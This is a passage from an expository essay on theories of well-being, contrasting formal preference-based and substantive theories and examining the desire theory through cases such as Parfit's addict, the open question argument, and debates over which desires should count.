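# Formal theories of well-being, choice-based measures of welfare, and the choice of objectives

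## Well-being and the two kinds of theory about it

Well-being, also called welfare, is what is good for a person in itself rather than as a means to something else. There are two kinds of theory about it. A *substantive* theory lists the things that are good for people, such as pleasure, friendship or knowledge. A *formal* theory instead gives a method for finding out what is good for someone, usually by looking at what she prefers. Most economists work with a formal theory. It appeals to those who must act for people with differing values, such as a finance ministry or a company that designs AI systems, because it seems to offer an objective without an argument about the good life. Philosophers and economists dispute whether it does.

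### What the word covers

The key words in the definition are "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness is also different from well-being. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but that leaves open whether it was good for the donor. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, adds that we can easily imagine someone whose upright life does her no good at all. He also distinguishes a person's well-being from the goodness of the world, since some wicked people are well off, even if it is a bad thing that they are.

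Well-being concerns how a person's life goes, either over a stretch of time or as a whole. It takes in the bad parts too, so someone in terrible and permanent agony has negative well-being. In everyday speech the word mostly has to do with health, which may well be part of what is good for a person, though hardly anyone thinks it is the whole. "Happiness" often means something narrower than well-being, a passing mood ("You look happy today").

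The definition also excludes things that improve a life only through their effects. Heathwood notes that winning the lottery might improve a life, but only through effects such as being able to pay for college, and the value of college may lie wholly in further effects. A theory of well-being is about what is good for a person in itself.

Some philosophers have objected to the notion of well-being itself. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call pleasure "good for me" I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good, so "for me" adds nothing. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he had to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value we want to make. T. M. Scanlon objected in 1998 that a theory of well-being would have to explain what unites such different things as success in one's aims and good personal relations, and that nobody is likely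 to find such an explanation. But people do weigh these things against each other, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends.

### Three families of theory

Heathwood begins by listing some things that seem to make lives better, including enjoyment, freedom, knowledge, health, friendship, being in love and getting what one wants. Most people want and enjoy nearly all of them. The families of theory disagree more about what makes these things good than about which things belong on the list.

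Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist among the early utilitarians, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. By that measure, a long enough life as a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasure throughout, must be better than eighty full human years. Some hedonists accept this. J. S. Mill avoided it by also counting a pleasure's quality, so that no amount of a low pleasure need add up to a high one. Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share a single feeling, so some hedonists define a pleasure as any experience the person wants to continue, which brings them close to the desire theory. The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user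 a lifetime of delightful illusions.

According to the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Economists talk of preferences instead, and call it the preference satisfaction theory. A preference is satisfied, in this technical sense, if things are as the person prefers, however she feels about it and even if she never finds out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron's description of the view as "the dominant account among economists and philosophers over the last century or so". The theory has well-known problems, mostly with desires for things that harm the person who has them.

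Objective list theorists hold that at least some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Some explain the items on the list by human nature, which knowledge or friendship is supposed to perfect, and others by basic needs. Others think each item is good in its own way and offer no further explanation. Heathwood tests the view with the case of Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life and so acquires a vast knowledge of insects. He does not care about this knowledge, never will, and has no use for it. Many people judge that Henry is no better off, which counts against putting knowledge on the list, and a critic can construct a similar case for any other item that someone could fail to care about. The hybrid theory is a compromise, on which a life goes better when a person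 wants or likes things that are also worth having.

In Heathwood's sense, a good is objective if a person can have it without a favourable attitude to anything. Whether the good is measurable or outside the mind doesn't affect whether it counts as objective in this debate. Knowledge, for example, is an objective good even though it is at least partly a state of mind. Being happy about one's job is a subjective good because it is itself a favourable attitude.

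### Theory, measure and objective

A theory of well-being explains what it is to be well off. A measure is a procedure that yields a reading, such as a survey answer or a price. An objective is what a government, a company or the designer of a machine tries to bring about. People often confuse the three, especially when the same word can refer to all of them.

In a notorious memorandum from December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, suggested to colleagues, not seriously, that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. Hausman and McPherson, in *The Philosophical Foundations of Mainstream Normative Economics*, reconstruct his reasoning as an argument whose premises include a theory of well-being and an objective. The theory is that whatever well-informed and rational people prefer makes them better off. The objective is to adopt policies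 that make people better off. Willingness to pay is the measure that connects the two. Economists can estimate it for clean air, for example, by comparing house prices in towns that are alike in everything except their air.

A critic could reject the theory, the measure, or the objective and keep the other two. She could accept the theory but object to the measure, since poor people offer little for clean air partly because they have little money. She could accept both but reject the objective, because the exchange exploits poverty and justice matters as well as welfare. Or she could accept the objective but deny the theory, because people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. Hausman and McPherson raise all of these objections, and a reply to one does not answer the others.

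A hedonist may use people's choices as her measure of well-being if she thinks people are good at choosing what will please them. Life satisfaction can be a measure, when researchers with quite different theories use survey answers about how satisfied people are with their lives, or a theory, when someone claims that well-being *consists in* being satisfied with one's life. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that this theory always has the same implications as the version of the desire theory that counts desires about one's life as a whole.

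### The formal and the substantive

The terms "formal" and "substantive" entered this debate from the philosophy of economics, especially the work of Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson. *Hausman's Evidential View of Preferences* (Weig 2019) reports the distinction as they draw it in a later book with Debra Satz. Hedonism and objective list theories are substantive because they specify what is intrinsically good for people, such as happiness or bodily health. The preference satisfaction theory is formal because it specifies only how to determine which things are good for someone. O'Brien similarly divides theories of well-being into desire theories and "substantive good" theories.

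Economists had already used the idea for rationality. As Hausman, in *Philosophy of Economics*, explains, the standard theory of rational choice places conditions on the structure of a person's preferences and none on their content. They must be complete, so that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she prefers *x* to *z*. Given some further technical conditions, a utility function *U* can then represent her ranking:

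*U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) if and only if she prefers *x* to *y*.

Utility in this sense is a number that marks a place in a ranking, not something people seek or enjoy. A selfish person, a saint and someone bent on evil can all have perfectly rational preferences. By contrast, the claim that rational people pursue their own interests is a substantive theory of rationality, because it specifies what they aim for.

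The formal theory of well-being adds to this ranking the claim that *x* is better for her than *y* if and only if she prefers *x* to *y*. This claim doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the ranking would exist, and *U* would represent it, even if half of what she preferred were bad for her.

The line between the two kinds of theory is hard to draw. If the satisfaction of their desires is all that is good for people, then "the satisfaction of desire" looks like the only entry on a list of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on well-being accepts that effectively the same theory can take either form.

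### Which things, and why

The philosopher Roger Crisp separates two questions about well-being. The *enumerative* question is which things make up a person's well-being, and the *explanatory* question is why those things do. For example, two people can agree that pleasure is good for us, but one may think it is good because of how it feels and the other because we want it.

Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, argues that the usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists obscures the difference between the enumerative and explanatory questions. "Hedonism" sounds like an answer to the enumerative question, while the word "objective" belongs to the explanatory one. Some serious views also fit poorly into the division, such as L. W. Sumner's theory that welfare is authentic happiness, or the nihilist view that nothing is good for anyone. Woodard therefore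 proposes a separate classification for each question.

He sorts enumerative theories by two requirements. A theory meets the *experience requirement* if a person's well-being can consist only of her experiences. It meets the *desire requirement* if her well-being can consist only of the satisfaction of her desires, or of desires suitably related to hers, such as those she would have with better information. The requirements are independent in most versions, so they give four classes of theory.

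| | Only satisfied desires count | Other things can count |
|---|---|---|
| **Only experiences count** | Hedonism, if a pleasure is an experience one desires | Hedonism, if a pleasure is an experience with a certain feel |
| **Things other than experiences can count** | Standard desire theories; hybrids on which a good must be desired and also liked | Most lists with items such as knowledge; theories on which different things are good for different people |

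Woodard also divides explanatory theories into four classes. An explanation is *subjective* if it appeals only to the person's own attitudes, and *objective* if it appeals at least partly to objective values. A *naturalist* explanation, such as one based on biological function, fits neither description. The fourth class is *no-answer* views, on which no true, general and informative explanation exists. Woodard reads Scanlon as leaning towards this kind of view.

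With four answers to each question, there are at least sixteen combinations, though not all are attractive. One that matters for formal theories holds that what is good for Smith is whatever she desires, because by forming and satisfying desires she fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent, which is objectively valuable. This view lists the same goods as a desire theory but gives an objective explanation of why they are good. A government that consulted only Smith's preferences could therefore still be acting on a contested view of what is valuable in human life.

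Guy Fletcher, whom Woodard discusses, had claimed that desire theories are explanatory only. He thought it would be redundant to add that the things which are good for Smith are those that satisfy her desires. Eden Lin replied in 2017 that this is a mistake and that every major theory of welfare, properly understood, is both enumerative and explanatory. Suppose an evening with friends was good for Smith. A hedonist will identify the pleasure in it as what was good for her, and say it was good because it was pleasant. A desire theorist will identify the fact that Smith got what she wanted, and give that as the reason. Both theorists identify something good and explain why it was good. Their explanations go about equally deep, since neither theorist has said why pleasantness, or getting what one wants, should make anything good for anyone.

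If Lin is right, and the case looks strong, we can still ask both questions, but they do not sort theories into two groups, so "formal" cannot mean "explanatory and not enumerative". Theories still differ in how much we can learn from them about what is good for a person before we meet her. From hedonism, we know to look for pleasure in Smith's life, but from the desire theory we know only to look for what she desires, which could be anything. Woodard grants that "whatever Smith desires" is an enumeration, though not a very informative one. This difference is useful to somebody who wants to avoid drawing up a list for other people, but it concerns only what is on the list. Desire theorists, like hedonists, still take a position on why those things are good.

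### Formal, descriptive, descriptively adequate

Any theory of well-being, including a formal one, is about what is good, so "formal" does not mean "descriptive". We can state and check a descriptive claim without judging what is good. "She prefers tea to coffee" is a descriptive claim. "Tea is better for her because she prefers it" fits a formal theory, but it makes a judgement about what is good for her. The two terms are easy to confuse in economics, where, as Weig observes, many practitioners regard their subject as value-free and would like a value-free notion of welfare.

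Sumner's phrase "descriptive adequacy" has a different meaning. He requires a theory of welfare to fit our ordinary experience of well-being, as expressed in judgements such as that a friend is doing badly or that a new job has been good for someone. A theory that lists many goods can pass this test without being formal or descriptive in the earlier sense, while a formal theory can fail it by implying that people are doing well when nobody would ordinarily say so.

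### Why a formal theory appeals to economists and liberals

Liberals are drawn to the apparent neutrality of a preference standard of welfare. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets out two requirements on a public standard of welfare in a society whose members hold different values. As far as is reasonable, each person should be able to recognise in the standard the things she wants for herself, with the weight she gives them, and the standard should not rank one conception of welfare above another. Richard Arneson argued in 1990 that a preference standard meets both requirements best, provided it uses the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after ideal deliberation, when she is calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. He compares the good to "an empty basket that is filled for each individual" by her own considered judgements.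 The image captures the view's appeal, which is that the state supplies the standard but leaves its content to each person. Voorhoeve quotes the line but rejects the view, because people also care which preferences they have, and those preferences change.

The theory also appeals because it seems to rule out paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good, but this is a weaker reason to accept it than it looks. Hausman points out that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, overruling someone's preferences could never be good for her, so the issue cannot arise. Hausman and McPherson reply that there are better ways to oppose paternalism than to claim, falsely, that nobody ever prefers what is harmful. Mill attacked coercion in *On Liberty* without claiming that whatever people choose is good for them. Someone can believe in a demanding, even élitist, list of goods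 and still hold that nobody may force them on anyone, or can put autonomy on the list. Whether to interfere is a question about what governments may do, and no theory of well-being settles it alone.

Measurement probably did the most to win over economists. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare between people, whereas choices are observable. Economists could infer a ranking from people's choices, represent it with a utility function and use money as a yardstick. Hausman connects this to welfare as follows. If people are rational and care only about their own interests, they will prefer *x* to *y* exactly when they *believe* that *x* is better for them. If their beliefs are also correct, they will prefer *x* to *y* exactly when *x* *is* better for them.

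The argument is valid, but it supports using preferences to measure welfare, not a theory of what welfare is. As Hausman and McPherson say, under these assumptions preferences would be a good guide to what makes people better off, whatever welfare turned out to be. A hedonist could accept every step, and so could someone who thought welfare consisted of fifteen different goods, as long as she also thought that people knew what those goods were and cared about nothing else. The conclusion that welfare *is* the satisfaction of preferences needs a further premise, that there is nothing more to being better off than getting what one prefers. That premise doesn't follow from the assumptions that people are rational, self-interested and well informed.

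Suppose a woman scrolls through a video feed on her phone for two hours every night and says she wishes she did not. Nobody makes her do it, and after some months she knows what the feed is like. The company that runs the feed has a record of the two hours but probably has no record of her wish. A hedonist would ask how she feels during those hours and the next morning. An objective list theorist would ask what the scrolling displaces, perhaps sleep or a call to a friend. Someone with a formal theory has to go by her preferences, but her nightly scrolling and her stated wish suggest different preferences.

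## The claim that well-being is getting what one desires

To judge the desire theory by a case like the woman who scrolls every night and wishes she did not, we need an exact statement of it. In its simplest form the theory is this:

A state of affairs is good in itself for a person if, and because, she desires it and it occurs.

According to the desire theory of well-being, if a person desires something and it occurs, that is good for her because she desires it, and if it does not occur, that is bad for her. Desire theorists therefore disagree with people who think that we merely happen to desire what is good for us. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, adds two claims that most defenders accept. The first is that nothing else makes a person better or worse off, except by helping to satisfy or frustrate her desires. The second is that the size of the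 benefit or harm is proportional to the strength of the desire.

The person need not feel satisfied, or even know that she got what she wanted. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines an exile who can get no news of his children and wants their lives to go well. If they do go well, the simple theory counts this as a benefit to him, though nothing in his experience changes. (Parfit thought this too generous, and preferred a version that counts only desires about one's own life.)

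Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes how economists came to adopt the theory. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He used desires only to connect those states to sums of money, which he could measure. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and identified welfare with the satisfaction of desires. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

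### Arguments for the theory

The desire theory allows different things to be good for different people. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers, because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Parfit, who takes the example from James Griffin, says that a theory based on preferences can hold that Freud's life went better as he preferred it. On the same theory, euphoria would be better for a patient who preferred it. An objective list can allow for some of this variety, since clear thought and freedom from pain could both be on it, but somebody would have to decide how much each item weighs, whereas the desire theory leaves that to each patient.

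The best-known argument for this claim is that something can be good for people only if it appeals to them in some way. In 1986 Peter Railton wrote that a person's good "must have a connection with what he would find in some degree compelling", at least if he were rational and aware. It is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that do not interest her and never will. Henry's unwanted knowledge of insects is an example.

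Railton's demand, however, is weaker than the desire theory, because it requires only some connection between a person's good and her attitudes. Mariqueo-Russell allows that a theory on which well-being is happiness can supply that connection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on well-being points out that a hybrid theory can too. Some critics reject the demand itself. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, argues that health and political freedom benefit people who never think about them and who discover the benefit only after losing them. A desire theorist could answer that people who badly miss their freedom probably wanted it all along without thinking about it.

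The theory also gives a single explanation of why many different things are good. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so the theory implies that they are good for nearly everyone, which would explain why they look like universal goods. Heathwood makes a similar argument about pleasure. If a pleasure is by nature an experience that the person wants to be having, the desire theory already accounts for its value. If it is only a certain kind of feeling, which someone could be indifferent to, it is unclear why the feeling should be good for that person.

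Desire theorists can also explain what is wrong with Nozick's experience machine. A woman who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants if she only hallucinates having written one. Mariqueo-Russell warns that this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the machine might satisfy so many of her desires for pleasant sensations that she would be better off overall.

### The angry adolescent and the addictive drug

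The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a boy who is so angry at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If what is best for a person at any moment is whatever he most wants at that moment, pulling the trigger would be best for the boy, which is absurd.

The usual repair is to add up desire satisfaction over the whole life. One life open to the boy ends that evening with a single fierce desire satisfied, while in the other that desire goes unsatisfied, but he may forget it within a week and then perhaps spend decades getting things he wants. The second total is much larger, so the theory now implies that he should put the gun down. This repair counts desires that the boy will have only if he lives. Parfit argues that we have to count such desires anyway when we compare the alternatives open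 to someone.

But adding up desires over a life leads to a different problem, which Parfit illustrates by imagining that he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if you did not satisfy it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies. The injections give no pleasure, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. You have a fairly weak desire not to be an addict, since the addiction causes you little inconvenience beyond having to carry the drug around.

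Suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 10, the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1, and you live for another 40 years, or 14,600 days. A satisfied desire adds its strength to the total, and a frustrated one subtracts it. The wish not to be an addict counts once a day.

| | Life with the drug | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Morning desires | 14,600 × 10 = +146,000 | 0 |
| Wish not to be an addict | 14,600 × (−1) = −14,600 | 14,600 × (+1) = +14,600 |
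| All other desires | the same | the same |
| Total, leaving out the other desires | +131,400 | +14,600 |

The addict's total is higher by 116,800. Each day the drug adds 10 and turns the wish from +1 to −1. The exact numbers do not matter much, because the addict's total is higher whenever the craving is more than twice as strong as the wish to be free of it. If the drug produced a craving of strength 20, her total would rise by another 146,000, though nothing else about her days would have changed. It is hard to believe that she would have gained anything. The mistake is to count the satisfaction of desires that the drug itself created, since giving someone a new want and then meeting it would then always be a benefit.

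One solution is to count only frustrated desires. The addict then scores −14,600 and the non-addict zero, which at least ranks them correctly. Mariqueo-Russell cites this view from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. But it implies that nothing ever makes anyone better off, and that the best possible life scores zero.

We might instead ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in great pain strongly desires to be out of that state and would prefer not to have that desire either, so the rule would imply that the pain is not bad for him. Parfit counts only "global" preferences, which are about a life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You prefer the life without the drug, so on this view that life is better for you. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and have no global preferences, and that animals cannot have them,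 yet their lives can go well or badly.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends adding up fulfilled desires. He doubts that someone could, as in Parfit's case, badly want an injection, know that she is getting it and still want it while it happens, yet feel no pleasure. If she does enjoy it, her habit is like loving morning coffee and always having some. Her dislike of being an addict would be like the aversion to an innocent pleasure that a severe religious upbringing can leave behind. The word "addiction" may also mislead us, since a standard psychology textbook defines it by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit has ruled these out.

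In his other article Heathwood suggests that people can be disposed to get a thing without finding it appealing, and that perhaps only desires for things they find appealing should count toward well-being. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that people can similarly want something without liking it, and that this helps to explain addiction.

These replies weaken Parfit's objection. If the injection appeals to the addict, it is less absurd to say that she benefits, and if it does not, her craving is left out of the sum. However, under the second reply the theory counts only desires for what a person finds attractive, and these are hard to detect from outside. The company that runs the video feed knows that the woman was disposed to scroll for two hours, but it doesn't know whether the feed appealed to her, so it can't tell whether her desire to scroll counts toward her well-being.

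### Do we want things because they are good?

Aristotle wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". Someone who wants to write a great novel thinks it would be a fine thing to have done, and her reason for thinking so is not that it would satisfy her desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article suggests that the general fault behind the problem cases may be that the desire theory gets the explanation backwards. Parfit describes the same disagreement over deception. Desire theorists hold that being deceived is bad for people because they do not want it, while objective list theorists hold that people do not want it because it is bad for them.

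The theory is especially awkward for a person thinking about her own interests. She asks what would be good for her in order to decide what to want, but under the theory, the answer depends on what she wants. In one extreme case this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man, out of self-loathing, wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, his one desire is satisfied, so he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his one desire is frustrated, so he is badly off.

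A desire theorist can agree that we want things for reasons, and say that the reasons are ordinary features of those things. A novelist may want to write a novel because it would be beautiful and strangers would read it. Those features may not appeal to her brother, and the theory uses this difference to explain why writing a novel would be good for her and not for him. The theory doesn't require her to want the novel as a means to satisfying a desire. Spinoza even claimed, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, that we judge a thing to be good because we desire it, which reverses Aristotle's view that we desire a thing because it seems good to us.

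The desire theory seems right about some goods. Parfit notes that people who take certain drugs report that their sensations are unchanged but that they no longer dislike them, and we would regard such drugs as effective painkillers. This suggests that a pain is bad because the person dislikes it. The theory seems less plausible for deception, since most of us would pity a man whose friends all secretly despised him, even if he had stopped caring what they thought.

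Desire theorists might argue that wanting supplies the value in a life, since a life full of knowledge and love seems to have little value if we remove every trace of wanting or enjoying it. Hedonists have long argued in a similar way, and Parfit explains that the inference fails because it assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps knowledge is worth nothing to someone who does not want it, and a satisfied desire for something worthless is worth nothing either, but knowledge that a person strongly wants is worth a great deal. Removing the desire would then still leave little of value, even though the desire did not supply the value on its own.

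Reichlin thinks that our desires reveal what is good without making it good. If most people want something and are still satisfied long after they get it, that is evidence that it is good. If it regularly disappoints them, the desire was misleading. This is a natural account of disappointment. But Reichlin's tests for a good are largely about attitudes, such as whether people enjoy the thing and miss it when it is gone. A desire theorist may wonder what is left for its goodness to explain. Reichlin answers that basic features of human nature underlie these attitudes. I doubt that a survey could decide between the two views, since both sides could accept every fact about what people want and how they feel when they get it.

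### A definition or a value judgement?

Parfit nevertheless calls the desire theory "purely descriptive", because it does not appeal to facts about value. He is partly right, since an economist who applies the theory needs to know only what a person desires and what happens. But if we know only that she wanted the flat and got it, we still need a reason to conclude that getting it was good for her.

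One possible reason is that the conclusion is true by definition. But if "good for her" meant "what she desires", then "She wants it, but is it good for her?" would be as senseless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and parents and doctors ask it all the time. This is the open question argument, which G. E. Moore used in 1903 against every attempt to define "good" in terms of natural facts. One of his targets was the suggestion that "good" means what we desire to desire. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* identifies the unnamed opponent as Bertrand Russell, who had proposed this definition in an 1897 paper to the Apostles, a secret society in Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the argument works equally well for other words, such as "right" and "duty". It also works for "good for", even though Moore thought that notion empty.

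If a woman is allergic to cherries, even a desire theorist can sensibly ask, "She wants the cherry pie, but is it good for her?", because eating the pie will frustrate many of her other desires. The addict is a better test of the claim, because in the calculation above she gets far more of what she wants than she would without the drug. Everyone can understand the question of whether her life is better for it, and many people who know what the words mean would answer no.

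Pigden shows that Moore's argument fails as a proof because it rests on two false assumptions. Moore assumed that when two expressions mean the same thing, every competent speaker can see this on reflection. If so, a correct analysis of a concept could never teach us anything, and much of Moore's own later work would have been pointless. He also assumed that words with different meanings stand for different properties. Yet "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but stand for the same thing. Being good for someone might likewise be the same property as being desired by her.

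Pigden defends a weaker version of the argument. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of something being desired without being good, that is evidence against the definition, though not conclusive. He targets David Lewis's sophisticated definition, on which the good is what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions, and has to appeal to Martin Luther's low opinion of human nature to cast doubt on it. The simple desire theory is much more vulnerable to the argument, since people often say that they want something and would be better off without wanting or getting it.

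Moore also used an older argument, taken from Henry Sidgwick, that matters more for policy. If "good for people" just means "what people want", then the advice "give people what they want, because it is good for them" amounts to "give people what they want, because it is what they want". Pigden calls this the barren tautology argument. It is a serious problem for an official who makes the theory true by definition and then cites it as a reason to build a road, but not for a philosopher who offers the definition only to explain how we use the word.

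A desire theorist can give up the definition and claim that being good for someone is the same property as being desired by that person, just as water is H₂O. But chemists had evidence for their claim, and the theorist needs evidence for hers. As far as I can see, it would be the arguments already given, about Freud's preference and about things that don't interest us. A theory can legitimately rest on such arguments, but it is then a value judgement, and someone can reject it without misunderstanding any word.

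### Changing the meaning of the word

Some naturalists, who think that value is part of the world that science studies, have tried to avoid this conclusion. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that philosophers replace the ordinary meaning of "good", which he thought too vague to be worth analysing, with a clearer notion based on the desires people would have after fully confronting the facts. Railton also argued that a good definition may revise ordinary meaning to some extent. Zoologists did something similar when they stopped counting whales as fish. The open question argument does not apply to such a proposal, because a person who openly changes the meaning of a word makes no claim about what it meant before.

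But we can still ask what the new definition is useful for. Zoologists wanted to classify and explain animals, and excluding whales from "fish" helped them do this. We use the word "well-being" to pick out what we should want for people when we care about them. A hedonist could redefine it as pleasure, and her definition would be just as clear. To choose between the two definitions, we would have to decide whether we should want Freud to think clearly in pain or be pleasantly confused, which is the question the new definition was supposed to let us avoid.

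A reformer also can't move too far from the old meaning of "well-being". If a ministry announced that well-being had risen because everyone now craved a new drug and had a free supply of it, most people would think the claim was false.

### Mixed claims

Economists and psychologists can still study well-being if the word carries a value judgement, but they have to be open about that judgement. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it on commuters, but they first have to decide what to count as well-being, and that decision limits what they can find. For example, a team that relies on life satisfaction surveys cannot find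 that someone who reports being dissatisfied with his life is doing well. "The new railway made residents better off by £40 million" is also mixed if the figure comes from what residents would pay for the railway.

Values enter science in many other ways. They influence which topics scientists study and how much evidence a regulator wants before deciding that a drug causes heart attacks. Alexandrova points out that the judgement contained in the word "well-being" would remain even if we removed all of these influences.

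In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that scientists can use a standard of value without endorsing it. The natural way to do this is to put the standard in an if-clause, as in "If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, then the railway increased it." An economist who says this asserts only the conditional. Alexandrova replies that scientists still have to choose which standards to study. They can't just adopt the public's view of well-being, because people disagree about what it is, and they can't cover every view, because there are too many, including the view that well-being is knowledge of God.

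Scientists also cannot leave the choice to philosophers or politicians, because value judgements recur throughout the research. Economists, for example, have to decide which preferences are "clean" enough to count. Scientists learn about value from their own work, too. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what life in institutions does to orphans.

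I find this more convincing as a reason to choose the if-clause carefully than as a reason to omit it. Alexandrova's first rule is that researchers should state which view of well-being they assume, and a researcher who does so has written something close to Nagel's conditional. The conditional is no longer enough when someone has to act, since a minister who builds the railway because it will increase well-being has accepted the if-clause.

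Alexandrova worries in particular that scientists may impose a view of well-being on people who have good reason to reject it, or may fail to notice that they have assumed one. Her example of an unnoticed assumption is economists who treat willingness to pay as the definition of well-being. A British Treasury economist told a civil servant she knew, "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

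She thinks mixed claims can still be objective, in the sense that a community has openly examined the values in them and so has reason to trust the claims. Once researchers have stated their assumptions, they should check whether their finding holds on other views of well-being. Good measures of child well-being may pass this test, because they track conditions that help children grow up healthy and happy, which matters on almost any theory. Other findings depend on the theory. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions. Later research has revised the second half of that result, but the example shows how whether growth increases well-being can depend on the measure.

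In such cases Alexandrova wants researchers and officials to deliberate with a representative sample of the people the measure will affect. She cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 and then adopted a measure that combines reported happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy. She admits that the deliberation she proposes would be expensive and might not work.

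A procedure like this can give people a reason to trust a measure, but it can't show that the measure is correct. Alexandrova does not assume that well-being is whatever people say it is. The statistics office also avoided some of the hardest choices by including as many items as it practically could. Such a list gives a government no guidance if life expectancy rises while happiness falls. Still, people consulted in this way can object that their well-being depends on more than getting what they want, and they have no chance to do so if the Treasury has already settled the question by definition.

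## Which desires should count

The simple desire theory counts every desire, including the addict's craving and the angry boy's wish to pull the trigger. Most defenders of the theory therefore count only some desires, and they disagree about which. Each proposes a filter that admits only the desires whose satisfaction is good for a person. If officials can state and apply a filter without judging what is good, they could still use the theory by finding out what people want and whether they get it. Otherwise they need a view of the good life.

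### Desires about oneself

People sometimes give up their own good for someone else's, and the simple theory has trouble allowing for this. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines that you and a good friend both badly want the last slice of a pizza. You say that you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. It was a small sacrifice, yet you did what you most wanted to do, so the theory seems to imply that you acted in your own interest. (If you had instead turned a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people, a desire theorist could reply that dying cost you a lifetime of satisfied desires. Giving up a slice of pizza has no such cost.)

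Parfit raised a related problem, using the example of a stranger you meet on a train. She has a disease that seems fatal, and you come to want very much for her to recover. You never meet again and soon forget her. Years later she recovers. On the simple theory, her recovery benefits you, though it makes no difference to your life.

Henry Sidgwick had already proposed to count only what a person desires for himself. This restriction deals with both cases, and we can state it in terms of what a desire is about, without saying what is good for anyone. But Heathwood objects that it excludes too much. If a fan wants most of all for her team to win, a win is surely good for her, even though her desire is about the team.

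Some philosophers therefore count a wider range of desires. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, discusses a version that counts only desires about conditions "significantly affecting" the person's own life. It includes desires for the well-being of family and close friends but excludes desires about the distant future. But "affecting" is ambiguous. If it covers any change, the stranger's recovery affects you when she takes the last seat on your bus. If it covers only changes that make your life better or worse, we need to know what makes a life better before we can apply the restriction. Harsanyi suspects that we don't need the restriction, because a "sensible person" will give such remote desires little weight anyway.

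*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* offers a test that avoids this problem. On this view, a satisfied desire benefits someone only while she is aware both that the thing has happened and that she wants it. This excludes the forgotten stranger's recovery, whatever we think of the wish. It also excludes the success of the exile's children, which some desire theorists would want to count. It doesn't exclude the pizza case, since you know that your friend got the slice and that you wanted this.

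### Desires about a whole life

Parfit's answer to the case of the addict was to count only global preferences. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant 2025) argues that this is the only version of the theory on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. That is a good reason to like it, because the addict herself decides that her craving does not matter. We can also state this restriction without a value judgement, since it depends only on how much of a life a preference is about.

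One view gives priority to a person's preferences about their whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age. He can now stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or gardener. He has no idea what life outside would be like, so he chooses to stay. His preference is about his whole life, but he might still have been better off outside.

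Heathwood adds that the global filter brings back the trolley case. Someone may prefer, all things considered, a short life that ends in saving five people, and the theory would then imply that this life was best for her. Adding up desires over a lifetime avoids this error but gives the wrong answer about the addict, a case that counting global preferences gets right.

### Informed desires

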